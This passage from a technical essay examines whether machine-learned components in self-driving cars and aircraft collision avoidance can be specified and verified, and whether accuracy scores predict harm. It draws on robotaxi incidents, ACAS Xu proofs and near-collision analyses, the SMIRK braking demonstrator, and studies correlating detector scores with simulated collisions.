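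The company tried to portray the event as an unforeseeable freak accident. Koopman and Widen disagree, calling it "highly problematic" to move a vehicle without first locating a pedestrian it has just struck. Better tracking might have prevented the dragging. A rule that the car must stay where it is after any collision until a person has checked around it might also have prevented it, without requiring a better model.

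In another of Koopman and Widen's cases, a robotaxi following a bus with a joint in the middle drove into the back of it. The taxi had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking system followed the front half and ignored the back. The detection model could have passed a test that checked only whether it detected vehicles. The taxi as a whole failed to keep its distance, which was surely required, but the cause may have been a gap in the requirements for tracking vehicles that bend.

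US traffic laws generally require drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In October 2025, the federal road safety regulator opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles to correct the behaviour.

Passing the stopped school bus broke the law, but it may or may not have violated Waymo's own requirements. The software may have failed to recognise the bus's signals, or it may have recognised them and followed a rule that allowed the car to move again too soon. Passing a stopped bus usually hurts nobody, but a child may be crossing in front of it.

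### The data that would settle the question

A single accident may not show whether a learned component met its requirement, because the requirement is often a rate. Suppose a pedestrian detection model has a limit on how many images of a person it can miss, and its requirement allows it to exceed that limit for 1 person in 2,000. A car then hits someone for whom the model exceeded the limit. If the fleet has encountered a million people, the requirement allows the model to exceed the limit for 500 of them. If records show that it did so for 300, the model met its requirement, and its error before the collision was one of those the engineers had accepted. If they show 900, the model did not meet its requirement, but the recording of the collision could look the same.

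Investigators would therefore need the manufacturer's requirements as they stood before the accident, along with records of the model's output, how the rest of the software used it, and how often similar errors occurred across the fleet. They would also need a sample of errors that hurt nobody, as a comparison group like Lutz's, to tell whether gaps in the requirements are more common in accidents than in harmless errors. People outside the manufacturer should sort the cases, because a company may prefer to describe a foreseeable gap as a freak event.

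Manufacturers are unlikely to publish all of this, but they could at least disclose what they changed after each accident. A company that retrains its model to meet an unchanged requirement has treated the accident as a departure from that requirement, while one that rewrites the requirement has found a gap in it.

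## Can the task of a learned component be fully specified?

A component is functionally correct only relative to a specification, and nobody has written a complete one for recognising a pedestrian. A manufacturer can close one gap by rewriting its pedestrian model's requirements after an accident, but others will probably remain. Engineers can specify more of the task when the inputs are a few numbers instead of an image, as in a system that advises aircraft how to avoid each other. Even so, after researchers had proved that the networks in such a system had several desirable properties, others found that aircraft following the networks' advice could collide.

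### Examples in place of rules

The rule for the machine with the rotating blade is to cut the power once the cover has risen 5 millimetres, and it applies in every case. A similar rule for the pedestrian model would have to give the right answer for every possible image. Developers don't know that rule, and if they could write it down, they wouldn't need to train a model. They know the right answers only for images that people have labelled.

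Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined what this means for the main functional safety standard for cars. The standard's development process depends on engineers fully specifying what a component does and verifying each refinement against its specification. A training set is necessarily incomplete, so it can't replace that specification. Training is not a form of verification either. It makes the model agree with the training images as far as it can, but that is little evidence that the model will detect a man crouching in the lane.

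Salay and colleagues also raise the possibility that recognising pedestrians is "inherently unspecifiable". "Pedestrian" is a human category, and there is evidence that people can define such categories only partly by rules and also need examples. A rule that pedestrians stand on two legs excludes wheelchair users, while a looser rule based on human shape includes shop dummies. Images can also be ambiguous. A life-size photograph of a woman on the back of a van can look almost the same to a camera as a real woman, so no rule that uses only the image could classify both correctly.

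The task is easier to specify at a higher level. "Identify pedestrians" is a complete but abstract requirement, and engineers can trace it to the harm they want to prevent. Specifying the task is harder at the next level down, where a tester needs to know the right output for each input. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 relax its demand for a complete specification for tasks like this one. Under their proposal, the standard could still require conventional programming wherever engineers can specify the whole function.

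The software part of the standard needed other changes too. Of the 34 techniques it lists for individual software units, about 40 per cent did not apply to a trained model, including a ban on using the same variable name for several purposes. A follow-up report, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), reviewed that part requirement by requirement and proposed adaptations.

The labels also contain errors. Suppose 1,000 pedestrians appear in a set of test images, and the labellers miss 20 who are in deep shade. The model finds 970 of the 980 labelled pedestrians and none of the other 20. Its measured detection rate is 99 per cent, but its true rate is 97 per cent. If the model had found some of the 20, the test would have counted those detections as false alarms. More careful labelling would solve this problem but would not settle cases on which careful people disagree,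 such as whether somebody climbing out of a parked car is a pedestrian yet.

### What people intend and what they specify

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) calls the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they specify the "semantic gap". The paper traces the gap to three causes: the system's surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in advance, the system is hard to predict, and it takes over decisions that people used to make by judgement.

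For example, a driver who comes across a broken-down lorry may cross a solid white line to get round it. This breaks a traffic law, but stopping could cause a rear-end collision. A human driver decides on the spot, whereas the engineers of an automated car must decide in advance when crossing the line is acceptable.

Machine learning lets developers show a system examples without spelling out what they intend. Burton and colleagues argue that this moves the difficulty from specifying the behaviour to demonstrating that the learned behaviour matches the developers' intention. In one illustration, a model gives an 83 per cent probability that part of a video frame shows a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it gives 26 per cent for a pedestrian and 67 per cent for a road sign.

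A medical example is AI Clinician, an experimental system that recommends doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis in intensive care. Doctors intend to cure the patient, but the developers had to specify a narrower goal. The system uses 48 recorded variables to assign the patient to one of 750 states, then recommends the doses that it predicts will lead towards better-scoring states. It ignores the patient's history and anything not in the electronic record, so it may recommend more fluid when a doctor could see that the patient already has too much. The developers can't simply treat doctors' decisions as the specification, because doctors disagree about the right balance of fluids and drugs.

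Engineers can narrow the gap by restricting what the system does. For example, they might let a car drive itself only on certain stretches of motorway, in good weather and without overtaking. Each restriction also makes the system less useful. This approach is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model because users choose its tasks.

### Partial specifications

If a complete specification is out of reach, developers can still require some things of a model. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, expresses such requirements as a contract:

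for every input i: if A(i), then G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the surroundings, M(i) for the model's output, and G for what the developers guarantee about that output. In the supplier's promise about the pedestrian model, daylight and the maximum speed are the assumptions, and the limit on misses is the guarantee.

Nobody can prove this for every input a real car might receive, so Burton replaces "every" with a probability:

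P(G holds, given that A holds) ≥ AC

The acceptance criterion, AC, is the lowest probability that the engineers will tolerate, so the contract becomes a bound on the error rate. In *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) believed that the functional safety standards of the time did not allow safety requirements with an explicit probability of failure. But some allowance for failure is unavoidable. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022), models for common classification tasks generally get between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 cases wrong, even after developers have applied many of the usual measures.

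An error rate also depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Burton considers it impossible to describe these frequencies perfectly for a system as complex as a self-driving car. Suppose a model misses 1 person in 1,000 by day and 1 in 20 at dusk. If 5 per cent of the people in the test images appear at dusk, the model misses about 0.3 per cent overall. In a town where 40 per cent of the people the car meets appear at dusk, the same model misses about 2 per cent.

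**Robustness conditions** require a model to give the same answer for every input within a chosen distance δ of a given input. This would prevent a small change to an image from switching the answer from pedestrian to road sign. A model can meet the condition and still be wrong, for example if it misses a man in the lane in the original image and in every slightly changed version. Developers also have to decide how large δ should be, because a large enough change to the image can change the correct answer, as when the man is no longer in the lane.

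Another option is to use **rules that must always hold**. Salay and colleagues suggest the rule that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which lets a program discard any taller detection as a false alarm. Such rules are easy to check, but they cover very little of the task. This one doesn't exclude the many lamp posts and road signs under 9 feet tall. It also has exceptions, so a car that applied it strictly might ignore a street performer on stilts.

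Finally, developers can state an **operational design domain**, the conditions under which the system should work. In Burton's contract, this domain is one of the assumptions. It excludes difficult cases such as night and snow, but the task remains just as hard to specify within the domain. For example, a man may still carry a mirror across the road in daylight. Something also has to detect when the car leaves the domain, because the contract guarantees nothing outside it.

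Developers can combine all four into a much better specification than "detect pedestrians", but it will still cover only the model failures that somebody expected.

### Forty-five networks that advise aircraft

The inputs to ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, are much simpler than a street scene. Its developers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters between two aircraft and stored it in a table. The table needed more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for a certified aircraft computer, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce it. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes 45 small networks that could replace the table and needed less than 3 megabytes in total.

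The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. There is one network for each combination of previous advice (five possibilities) and time (nine values). Each network takes the other five quantities as input and scores five options: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

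Unlike the pedestrian model, these networks have a nearly full specification, because the table gives the right advice for every entry. But an encounter will usually fall between entries, and a network could give bad advice there even if it matched the table at every entry. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out bad advice between entries.

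Katz and colleagues therefore proved properties that hold across whole ranges of inputs. One property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict", so the system must command a turn. The exact property covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, and nearly opposite headings. The aircraft itself must be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more. (For comparison, 1,000 feet per second is about 1,100 kilometres per hour.)

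The program Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. Each network contains 300 units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Once each unit's case is fixed, the network reduces to linear equations, which are easy to solve. Trying every combination would mean solving 2³⁰⁰ sets of equations, so Reluplex tries both cases for a unit only when it can't settle the case another way. It checked the property on 42 networks in about eight hours and found no input that broke it, which proves that it holds for all 42.

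Another property turned out to be a poor specification. Katz and colleagues expected that "clear of conflict" would never get the worst score when the intruder was far away and much slower. Using Reluplex, they found violations in 35 networks, but the behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even when the intruder is distant.

The property about an intruder straight ahead is sensible but does little to prevent a collision. At the speeds it covers, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second, so from 1,800 feet they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn would move the aircraft sideways by only about 25 feet in that time. To avoid the intruder, the system has to give good advice in the minute before that. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to prove that following the advice would avoid collisions.

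### Working backwards from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Bak and Tran analysed the closed loop, in which a network outputs an advisory, the aircraft turns, and its new position becomes part of the next input. They looked for near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally with no vertical separation. A near mid-air collision is a hazard rather than a harm, but it is much closer to harm than a property of one network's output is.

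The assumptions favoured the system. Its sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed all advice exactly and at once, and the intruder flew straight at a constant speed. A real system would have to cope with worse conditions, so it should at least be safe under these.

Bak and Tran started from the near collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all the near-collision states into 1,267,200 small groups by position, speed, heading and previous advice.
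2. For each group, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. They rounded those earlier states to points on a grid and ran the networks on each point. They kept only the states in which the networks would have given the advice that led to the near collision.
4. They repeated this, second by second, until no earlier states remained or the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, beyond the system's range.

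If no earlier states remain for any group, the rounded system is safe. If a path leads back beyond the system's range, two aircraft that start there will end up in a near collision in the rounded system. Bak and Tran replayed such paths with the original networks, without rounding, to check whether the near collision was real. If it was not, they could try again with a finer grid.

They found real near collisions in less than a minute. They describe four in detail:

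| Own speed (feet per second) | Intruder's speed (feet per second) | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 1,113 | The system commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the slow aircraft can't get out of the way |
| 114 | 1,100 | The aircraft is already clear of the intruder's path, and the system turns it back into that path |
| 964 | 1,198 | The aircraft start at different altitudes, and the system keeps advising a right turn until they meet |
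| 111 | 390 | After more than two minutes, the advice switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just before the near collision |

In the last case, the switch occurs as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, where the angle for its direction jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The direction barely changes, but the network receives a very different input. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause of the switch.

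The proof of the property about an intruder straight ahead was sound, but it did not cover any of these four cases, because the aircraft's own speed in each is below 980 feet per second.

Bak and Tran then restricted the aircraft's own speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. After checking 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes, they proved that the rounded system was safe in this range. The proof does not extend to the original networks, whose advice can differ between grid points. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. At a closing speed of 2,000 feet per second, an intruder could cross the danger zone in half a second. Bak and Tran say that a more conservative calculation could cover the time between checks.

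### A lesson for both sides

The case supports Leveson's view that engineers can't establish safety by checking components separately. The networks passed most of the checks researchers had devised for them, but several of the near collisions depended on how slowly the aircraft was flying. Discovering this required modeling the aircraft's motion as well as the networks.

Bak and Tran's work also supports the methods of people who care about correctness. They treated "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other" as a specification of the whole loop, and found the near collisions when they tried and failed to prove it. For comparison, they ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When the aircraft stayed at the same altitude throughout, a batch found about 17 near collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, it took about 14 batches to find one.

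The simulations did find some near collisions, though, so formal proof was not the only way to discover the problem. The choice of property probably mattered more than the method. Even random testing could reveal some of the collisions once the testers measured the distance between the aircraft, which another proof about a single network's output would not have done.

Bak and Tran's title uses "unsafe" in a stronger sense than safety standards usually do. Three of their four intruders were flying at roughly the speed of sound or faster, and a slow unmanned aircraft would rarely meet one that fast. Under the ISO/IEC definition, the system could still be safe if such encounters were rare enough. Developers of collision avoidance systems often compare the number of near collisions with and without the system, and ACAS Xu could do well on that measure. But Bak and Tran point out that a good overall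 result can hide collisions that the system causes, as in the second case. The networks were an early prototype, so the results don't show that current versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults.

### Networks that must match their table

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center have since used the table itself as the specification. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) worked with two simplified systems based on early ACAS X prototypes, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. They ran the networks on every entry in the tables and stored each entry that a network got wrong in a smaller table. In use, the system checks the smaller table first and runs the network only if it finds nothing there.

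This combination always agrees with the original table at its grid points, however inaccurate the network is. A less accurate network only increases the size of the smaller table. For turns, the networks got 99.65 per cent of the entries right, and the whole system needed less than 5 megabytes. For climbs and descents, they got 97.77 per cent right, and the system needed about 223 megabytes.

Christensen and colleagues describe the outputs as 100 per cent correct, meaning that they match the table. If the table's advice led two aircraft together, the combined system would give the same advice. The table's advice may have caused the first of Bak and Tran's near collisions, since they suggest that a longer range might have fixed it. The ACAS Xu requirements now call for surveillance out to about 85,000 feet for head-on encounters. The guarantee that outputs match the table also applies only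 at the grid points, although an earlier version of the method covered the regions between them.

### The size of the problem

Proofs about single networks have become much faster. Some of the original checks of the ACAS Xu properties took days. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses those properties as a benchmark and allows programs 116 seconds for each check. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) bounds the probability that a network breaks a property, which is useful when the property does not always hold. One competing method timed out in every test on the ACAS Xu networks. Neither the benchmark nor the probability bounds account for the aircraft's motion.

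Closed-loop proofs have to cover many more possibilities. Halving every step in Bak and Tran's grid would multiply the number of starting groups by 32. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a table for the full range of ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion states in each part, compared with 53,792 in their simplified system for turns. Much of the difference arises because the simplified system fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second.

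Researchers are also trying to drop the assumption of perfect sensors. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) addresses controllers that don't know the exact state of the system they control. Like Bak and Tran's method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can work backwards from the states engineers want to avoid. Its standard form also uses a grid, so each additional variable multiplies the computation required.

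A camera makes the problem far larger. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, a 100 by 100 pixel image would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, too many for any computer to try. A closed-loop proof for the braking car would also need a mathematical description of the image the camera records for every arrangement of people, light and traffic. Engineers can easily write the property they want to prove, that the car does not hit anyone, but to describe those images they would have to specify what pedestrians look like.

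## Does a more accurate model mean less harm?

Engineers can't yet prove that a car with a camera will never hit anyone, so they mostly measure how often its model is right. Higher accuracy often goes with fewer collisions, but harm also depends on which errors remain, whether they occur one at a time or several in a row, and how the rest of the system responds to them.

### From missed signs to missed images

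*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts with a safety limit and works out how accurate a model must be to meet it. Its example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a No Entry sign. A camera films the view ahead, and a neural network looks for the sign in each image. An ordinary program then counts the detections and decides whether to confirm the sign.

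If the system misses a sign, the aircraft could enter a taxiway from the wrong end or roll onto a road. But pilots also watch for the signs, so the safety assessment rates a failed warning as minor and allows one per 1,000 flight hours. The engineers who first analysed the system divided this allowance among its parts and assumed that an aircraft meets two signs on a four-hour flight. This gave the learned component a limit of 2×10⁻⁴, or two failures in 10,000 taxi operations. This limit would be too loose if pilots came to rely on the warnings and stopped watching for signs.

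The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, about 15.4 metres per second, and the network can detect a sign from up to 85 metres away. The aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, in which the network processes 12 images.

The program confirms a sign after six detections, in any order, so it fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If each image has the same probability p of a miss, independently of the others, the probability of failure is

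P(failure) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. When p is 0.1, the term for exactly seven misses is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7×10⁻⁵. The other terms add about 0.3×10⁻⁵, for a total of 5×10⁻⁵.

| Miss rate per image | Probability of missing the sign | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1/400 |
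| 0.1 | 5×10⁻⁵ | 1/4 |
| 0.124 | 2×10⁻⁴ | At the limit |
| 0.2 | 3.9×10⁻³ | About 20 times |

On these assumptions, a network that misses one image in ten is good enough, and a more accurate one is far safer. Halving the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.05 makes a missed sign about 100 times rarer.

The accuracy target also depends on the program that counts the detections. The network could miss about 17 per cent of images if the program needed only five detections, but only about 8 per cent if it needed seven. A lower threshold would also let through more false alarms, a problem Pai leaves to later work. An earlier analysis of the same system used the Poisson distribution instead of Pai's formula and allowed a miss rate of 19 per cent with a threshold of five. Under Pai's formula, those figures give a probability of about 4×10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

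Developers can only estimate the true miss rate from test images. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to be from the true average. The number of samples needed is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest error the developers will tolerate in the estimate, and δ is the maximum probability of a larger error. Pai sets ε to 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ to 0.001. These values give 26,393 independent samples. If the network missed 10 per cent of them, its true miss rate would very probably be below 0.112. Even at 0.112, the system's probability of missing a sign would be about 1×10⁻⁴, half the limit.

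### When the misses come together

Consecutive images of the same sign look much alike, so the misses are unlikely to be independent. Suppose a network detects nine out of ten signs in every image taken of them and never detects the tenth, perhaps because its paint has faded. Its recall, the share of sign images in which it detects the sign, is 90 per cent, as Pai requires. But the system misses one sign in ten, so its probability of failure is 0.1, which is 500 times the limit.

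Less extreme patterns can also break the limit. Suppose one sign in 100 stands in glare, and the network misses it in 60 per cent of images and the others in 9 per cent. Recall is slightly above 90 per cent, but the system misses about 67 signs in 10,000, which is 33 times the limit, and nearly all of those signs are in glare.

Low recall can be harmless too. A network that missed five of the 12 images of every sign would have a recall of 58 per cent, but the program would still confirm every sign.

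Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, since they come from one continuous video and a fixed network always gives the same output for the same input. The paper defends assuming independence when setting requirements, but not when verifying them. It argues that a network with random misses falls between one that is always right and one that is always wrong, and that requirements derived from random misses meet the limit by construction. Developers must then test the finished component on realistic, correlated images.

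The argument from the two extremes is weak because the network that never detects the tenth sign also lies between them, and it exceeds the limit 500-fold. The demand for realistic tests is more convincing because Pai's requirements include the original limit of 2×10⁻⁴ as well as the recall target. This network would therefore fail a test on whole approaches to signs, even though it would pass a test of recall alone.

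However, testing on whole approaches requires many approaches. At 12 images each, 26,393 images come from only about 2,200 approaches, and a system exactly at the limit would miss fewer than one sign across all of them, on average.

Long runs of misses occur in recordings of real traffic. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a vehicle almost straight ahead for which a detector produced no matching detection for about 16 seconds, or about 160 images in a row at ten images a second. If misses were independent, even a detector that missed half of all objects would practically never miss one that many times in a row. In another recording, a tracking program followed a non-existent object about 20 metres ahead for 19 seconds. These two examples were selected, so they don't show how common such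 runs are.

### Accuracy targets without a limit on harm

Developers have not always derived their accuracy targets from a limit on harm. SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that Swedish researchers and companies built as a public demonstrator. It runs only in a simulator, in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres per hour, on an otherwise empty country road with at most one pedestrian. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg et al., 2022) presents a complete safety case for SMIRK's learned component, built using AMLAS.

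When radar detects an object that the car would reach within four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, a novelty detector in what the developers call a safety cage, rejects unfamiliar images. If the first network detects a pedestrian and the second does not reject the image, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The requirements include an accuracy of 93 per cent within 80 metres and a miss rate of at most 7 per cent within 50 metres. False detections may occur in no more than 0.1 per cent of images. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, the network must not miss a pedestrian more than once. Unlike a recall target, this rule limits runs of misses.

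The 93 per cent target comes from a worked example in AMLAS, and the developers adapted most of the other targets from earlier papers. They checked that the figures were workable for SMIRK but did not derive them from a tolerable rate of collisions, so a reader can't tell from the network meeting every target how often the car would hit someone.

In testing, the network's misses clustered even in this simple simulated world. Before the safety cage checked its output, the network missed pedestrians in 0.14 per cent of the verification images within 80 metres. If those misses were independent, about 0.002 per cent of five-image sequences would contain two or more. The actual figure was 0.13 per cent, about 70 times as high.

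The safety cage reduced false detections within 80 metres from 330 to 23, but it raised the number of missed pedestrian images from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were within 50 metres, and more than 90 per cent of them involved one simulated figure, a construction worker. The average miss rate within 50 metres was 3.2 per cent, well below the 7 per cent limit, so checking the average against the limit would not reveal that the safety cage worked much worse for one kind of person.

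The safety cage also raised the share of five-image sequences with two or more misses to 2.3 per cent. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because their results use a limit of 3 per cent, but their written requirement allows only 1 per cent.

The developers also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with a pedestrian. Each time, the network detected the pedestrian in the first possible image and the car braked, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 metres per second and had hardly slowed when it hit them. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 metres per second to about 3 before hitting them. A more accurate network could not have helped either pedestrian, but a lower speed might have.

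### Do standard scores predict how a vehicle drives?

Researchers can test the link between accuracy and safety by scoring many models on recordings, letting each one drive a simulated car, and checking whether the models with better scores also drive better. Unlike the recordings, the simulation responds to what the model does, so it is a closed loop, as in Bak and Tran's analysis of ACAS Xu. A correlation of 1 between the scores and the driving results means they rise together in a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

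The best evidence that standard scores reflect safety comes from *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023). The study put 16 object detectors into the same simulated car and drove each over 36 routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. The standard score for detectors, average precision, combines how many real objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are false. Its correlation with the number of collisions was 0.90. A related score, which also counts errors in position, size, heading and speed, had a correlation of 0.91.

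The test favoured the standard scores in some ways. Only the detector changed, so differences in planning or braking could not obscure its effect. The 16 detectors were eight designs, each saved halfway through training and at the end. Some were therefore probably much worse than others, which makes a strong correlation easier to find. The scores also came from the sensor data of the same drives, whereas a developer normally has to predict performance on new roads.

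Standard scores have done worse for models that choose the car's path or steering. Developers often score these models by how far their planned path lies from the one a human driver took. In *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) point out that merging left or right can give the same error even if one lane is free and the other contains a car. They compared 82 driving models in the CARLA simulator. Two older scores, which ignore small steering errors, had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the simulator's driving score. A new score, which gives more weight to errors in situations where the model is uncertain, reached 0.69. In tests on small remote-controlled vehicles, however, an unweighted error did slightly better than the new score on the longer outdoor routes.

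Other researchers have scored driving models on rules about safe driving instead of distance from the human path. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested both on recordings and in CARLA. Distance from the human path did not correlate significantly with performance in CARLA, but a score that combines collisions, staying on the road, time to collision, progress and comfort correlated strongly with it.

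A car that drifts from the recorded path may also reach situations nobody has tested it in. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each planning program on the original recording and then on artificial camera views from positions near the end of the human driver's path. The views closest to where the program's own plan would have taken the car get more weight. Across 83 programs, this improved the correlation between these scores and closed-loop driving performance from 0.83 to 0.89.

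The table ignores the signs of the correlations. Those from Wang and colleagues compare rankings, and the others compare the scores themselves.

| Study | Systems compared | Score on recordings | Result in the simulator | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreier and colleagues | 16 object detectors | Average precision | Collisions | 0.90 |
| Schreier and colleagues | 16 object detectors | Average precision | Driving score | 0.81 |
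| Aich and colleagues | 82 driving models | Error weighted by uncertainty | Driving score | 0.69 |
| Cao and colleagues | 83 planning programs | Safe-driving rules, with artificial views | Closed-loop score | 0.89 |
| Wang and colleagues | 7 driving models | Distance from the human path | Driving score | 0.36 |
| Wang and colleagues | 8 driving models | Safe-driving rules | Driving score | 0.90 |
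| Wang and colleagues | 8 driving models | Collisions only | Driving score | 0.45 |

Most of these studies try to predict a driving score, which is not a measure of harm. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each mistake. In one version, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5, and each instance of driving too slowly multiplies it by 0.7. Two instances of slow driving therefore lower the score slightly more than hitting a pedestrian does.

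This makes the low figure for collisions in the last row harder to interpret. SafeDrive had the best collision result on recordings but came only fifth of eight in the simulator. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for slow driving, but the version of the driving score they used here reports slow driving separately. The driving score can't show whether SafeDrive would hurt fewer people. The eight models' collision results on recordings also ranged only from 97.8 to 99.5, which left little variation for a correlation to detect.

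*iPad* (2025), a paper on a driving model of that name, compared 20 saved versions of the model and even found negative correlations between collision measures on recordings and driving performance in the simulator. The paper suggests this may be because other vehicles react to the car in the simulator but only repeat their recorded movements in the test on recordings. A cautious path that avoids every recorded vehicle may leave the car stuck in traffic that reacts to it.

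Even a correlation of 0.90 with collisions shows only that vehicles using better-scoring detectors tended to crash less. Vehicles using any of the 16 could still crash far too often. The simulated routes also contain dense traffic and frequent trouble, so they mostly reveal common errors. A detector could do well on them and still miss a rare kind of pedestrian every time.

### Scores weighted by danger

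Average precision has the same weakness as the average error that Varshney examined. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that average precision does not account for even an object's type or speed. Several newer scores therefore give more weight to the errors most likely to hurt someone.

The simplest way to weight objects is by distance. When Schreier and colleagues gave nearby objects more weight, the correlation between average precision and collisions rose from 0.90 to 0.96. The correlation between average precision and the driving score fell, because the weighting favors cautious cars that complete less of the route. For an engineer concerned with harm, the weighted score is the better choice here, though 16 detectors are too few to be sure how much better it is.

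Kaul and colleagues convert each error into the braking it could require. In the simplest case, the car is closing at speed v on a missed object at distance R that keeps a constant speed, and the car's reaction time is t. To avoid a collision, the car must slow down at a rate of

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

If a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 kilometres per hour), with the 0.3-second reaction time they use, a person 60 metres away requires braking of only 1.8 metres per second squared. At 15 metres, the required braking is 9.1, close to the 10 they take as the limit of emergency braking. They score a missed object by the hardest braking it would have required at any moment while it went undetected. For a false detection, they estimate how much speed the car would lose by braking unnecessarily.

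On two large sets of recordings, 65 to 93 per cent of the errors fell below the danger thresholds the researchers had chosen. A developer could therefore halve a detector's error count without removing any dangerous errors. The percentages depend on the thresholds, and the researchers warn that their measures cannot replace closed-loop safety tests.

In *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) consider the direction of an error as well as its size. Some standard scores treat placing a truck one metre too near the same as placing it one metre too far away, but the second error is more dangerous because the car may brake too late. Their score therefore rewards a detector when its estimate covers the whole side of the object that faces the car and places it no farther away than it really is. They combine this score with a standard one, giving each equal weight.

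In their earlier simulations, the combined score had a correlation of 0.93 with the collision rate, compared with 0.70 for average precision and 0.81 for the standard score alone. The researchers designed the score they were testing, so a replication by another group would be useful. They also changed the training of SparseDrive, a model that detects objects and plans a path, to give more weight to the nearest parts of each object, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed how the model learned to detect objects and measured the effect on collisions.

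*EPSM* (2025) weights a missed object by how necessary it was to detect and how severe a collision would be. The resulting score is closer to risk as the safety standards define it, but the weights, like Varshney's losses, depend on more than the detector. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) grades detectors on a five-step scale from insufficient to excellent, but cautions that a good grade does not guarantee that the vehicle is safe.

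### When accuracy can stand in for safety

Accuracy is most useful for comparing two versions of a model in the same vehicle, at the same speeds and with the same program acting on its outputs. Schreier and colleagues ran a test of this kind, and average precision performed well in it. If the vehicle's speed or the driver's attention also changes, a better score may not mean less harm.

The score also has to count the events that can lead to harm, which are whole approaches to a sign for the No Entry system and encounters with a person for the braking car. Developers can use accuracy per image only if they have checked on real sequences how strongly the misses cluster. If the misses do cluster, developers can report the share of people or signs that the system fails to confirm in time.

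Errors that count equally in the score should do roughly equal harm. If they don't, developers need to weight them or report them in groups, for example by distance, lighting and type of person. The test data should contain those groups in about the proportions the vehicle will meet, with enough examples of the rare ones to estimate a separate miss rate for each. SMIRK's developers reported separate results for men, women and children, which revealed the problem with the construction worker.

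Developers also have to count misses and false alarms separately, because reducing one can increase the other, as happened with SMIRK's safety cage.

When these conditions hold, a higher score is good evidence that the new version is safer than the old one. But showing that either version is safe enough requires a limit, like the 2×10⁻⁴ in Pai's example, and a test of the whole system against it.

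## Can a low rate of harm be demonstrated?

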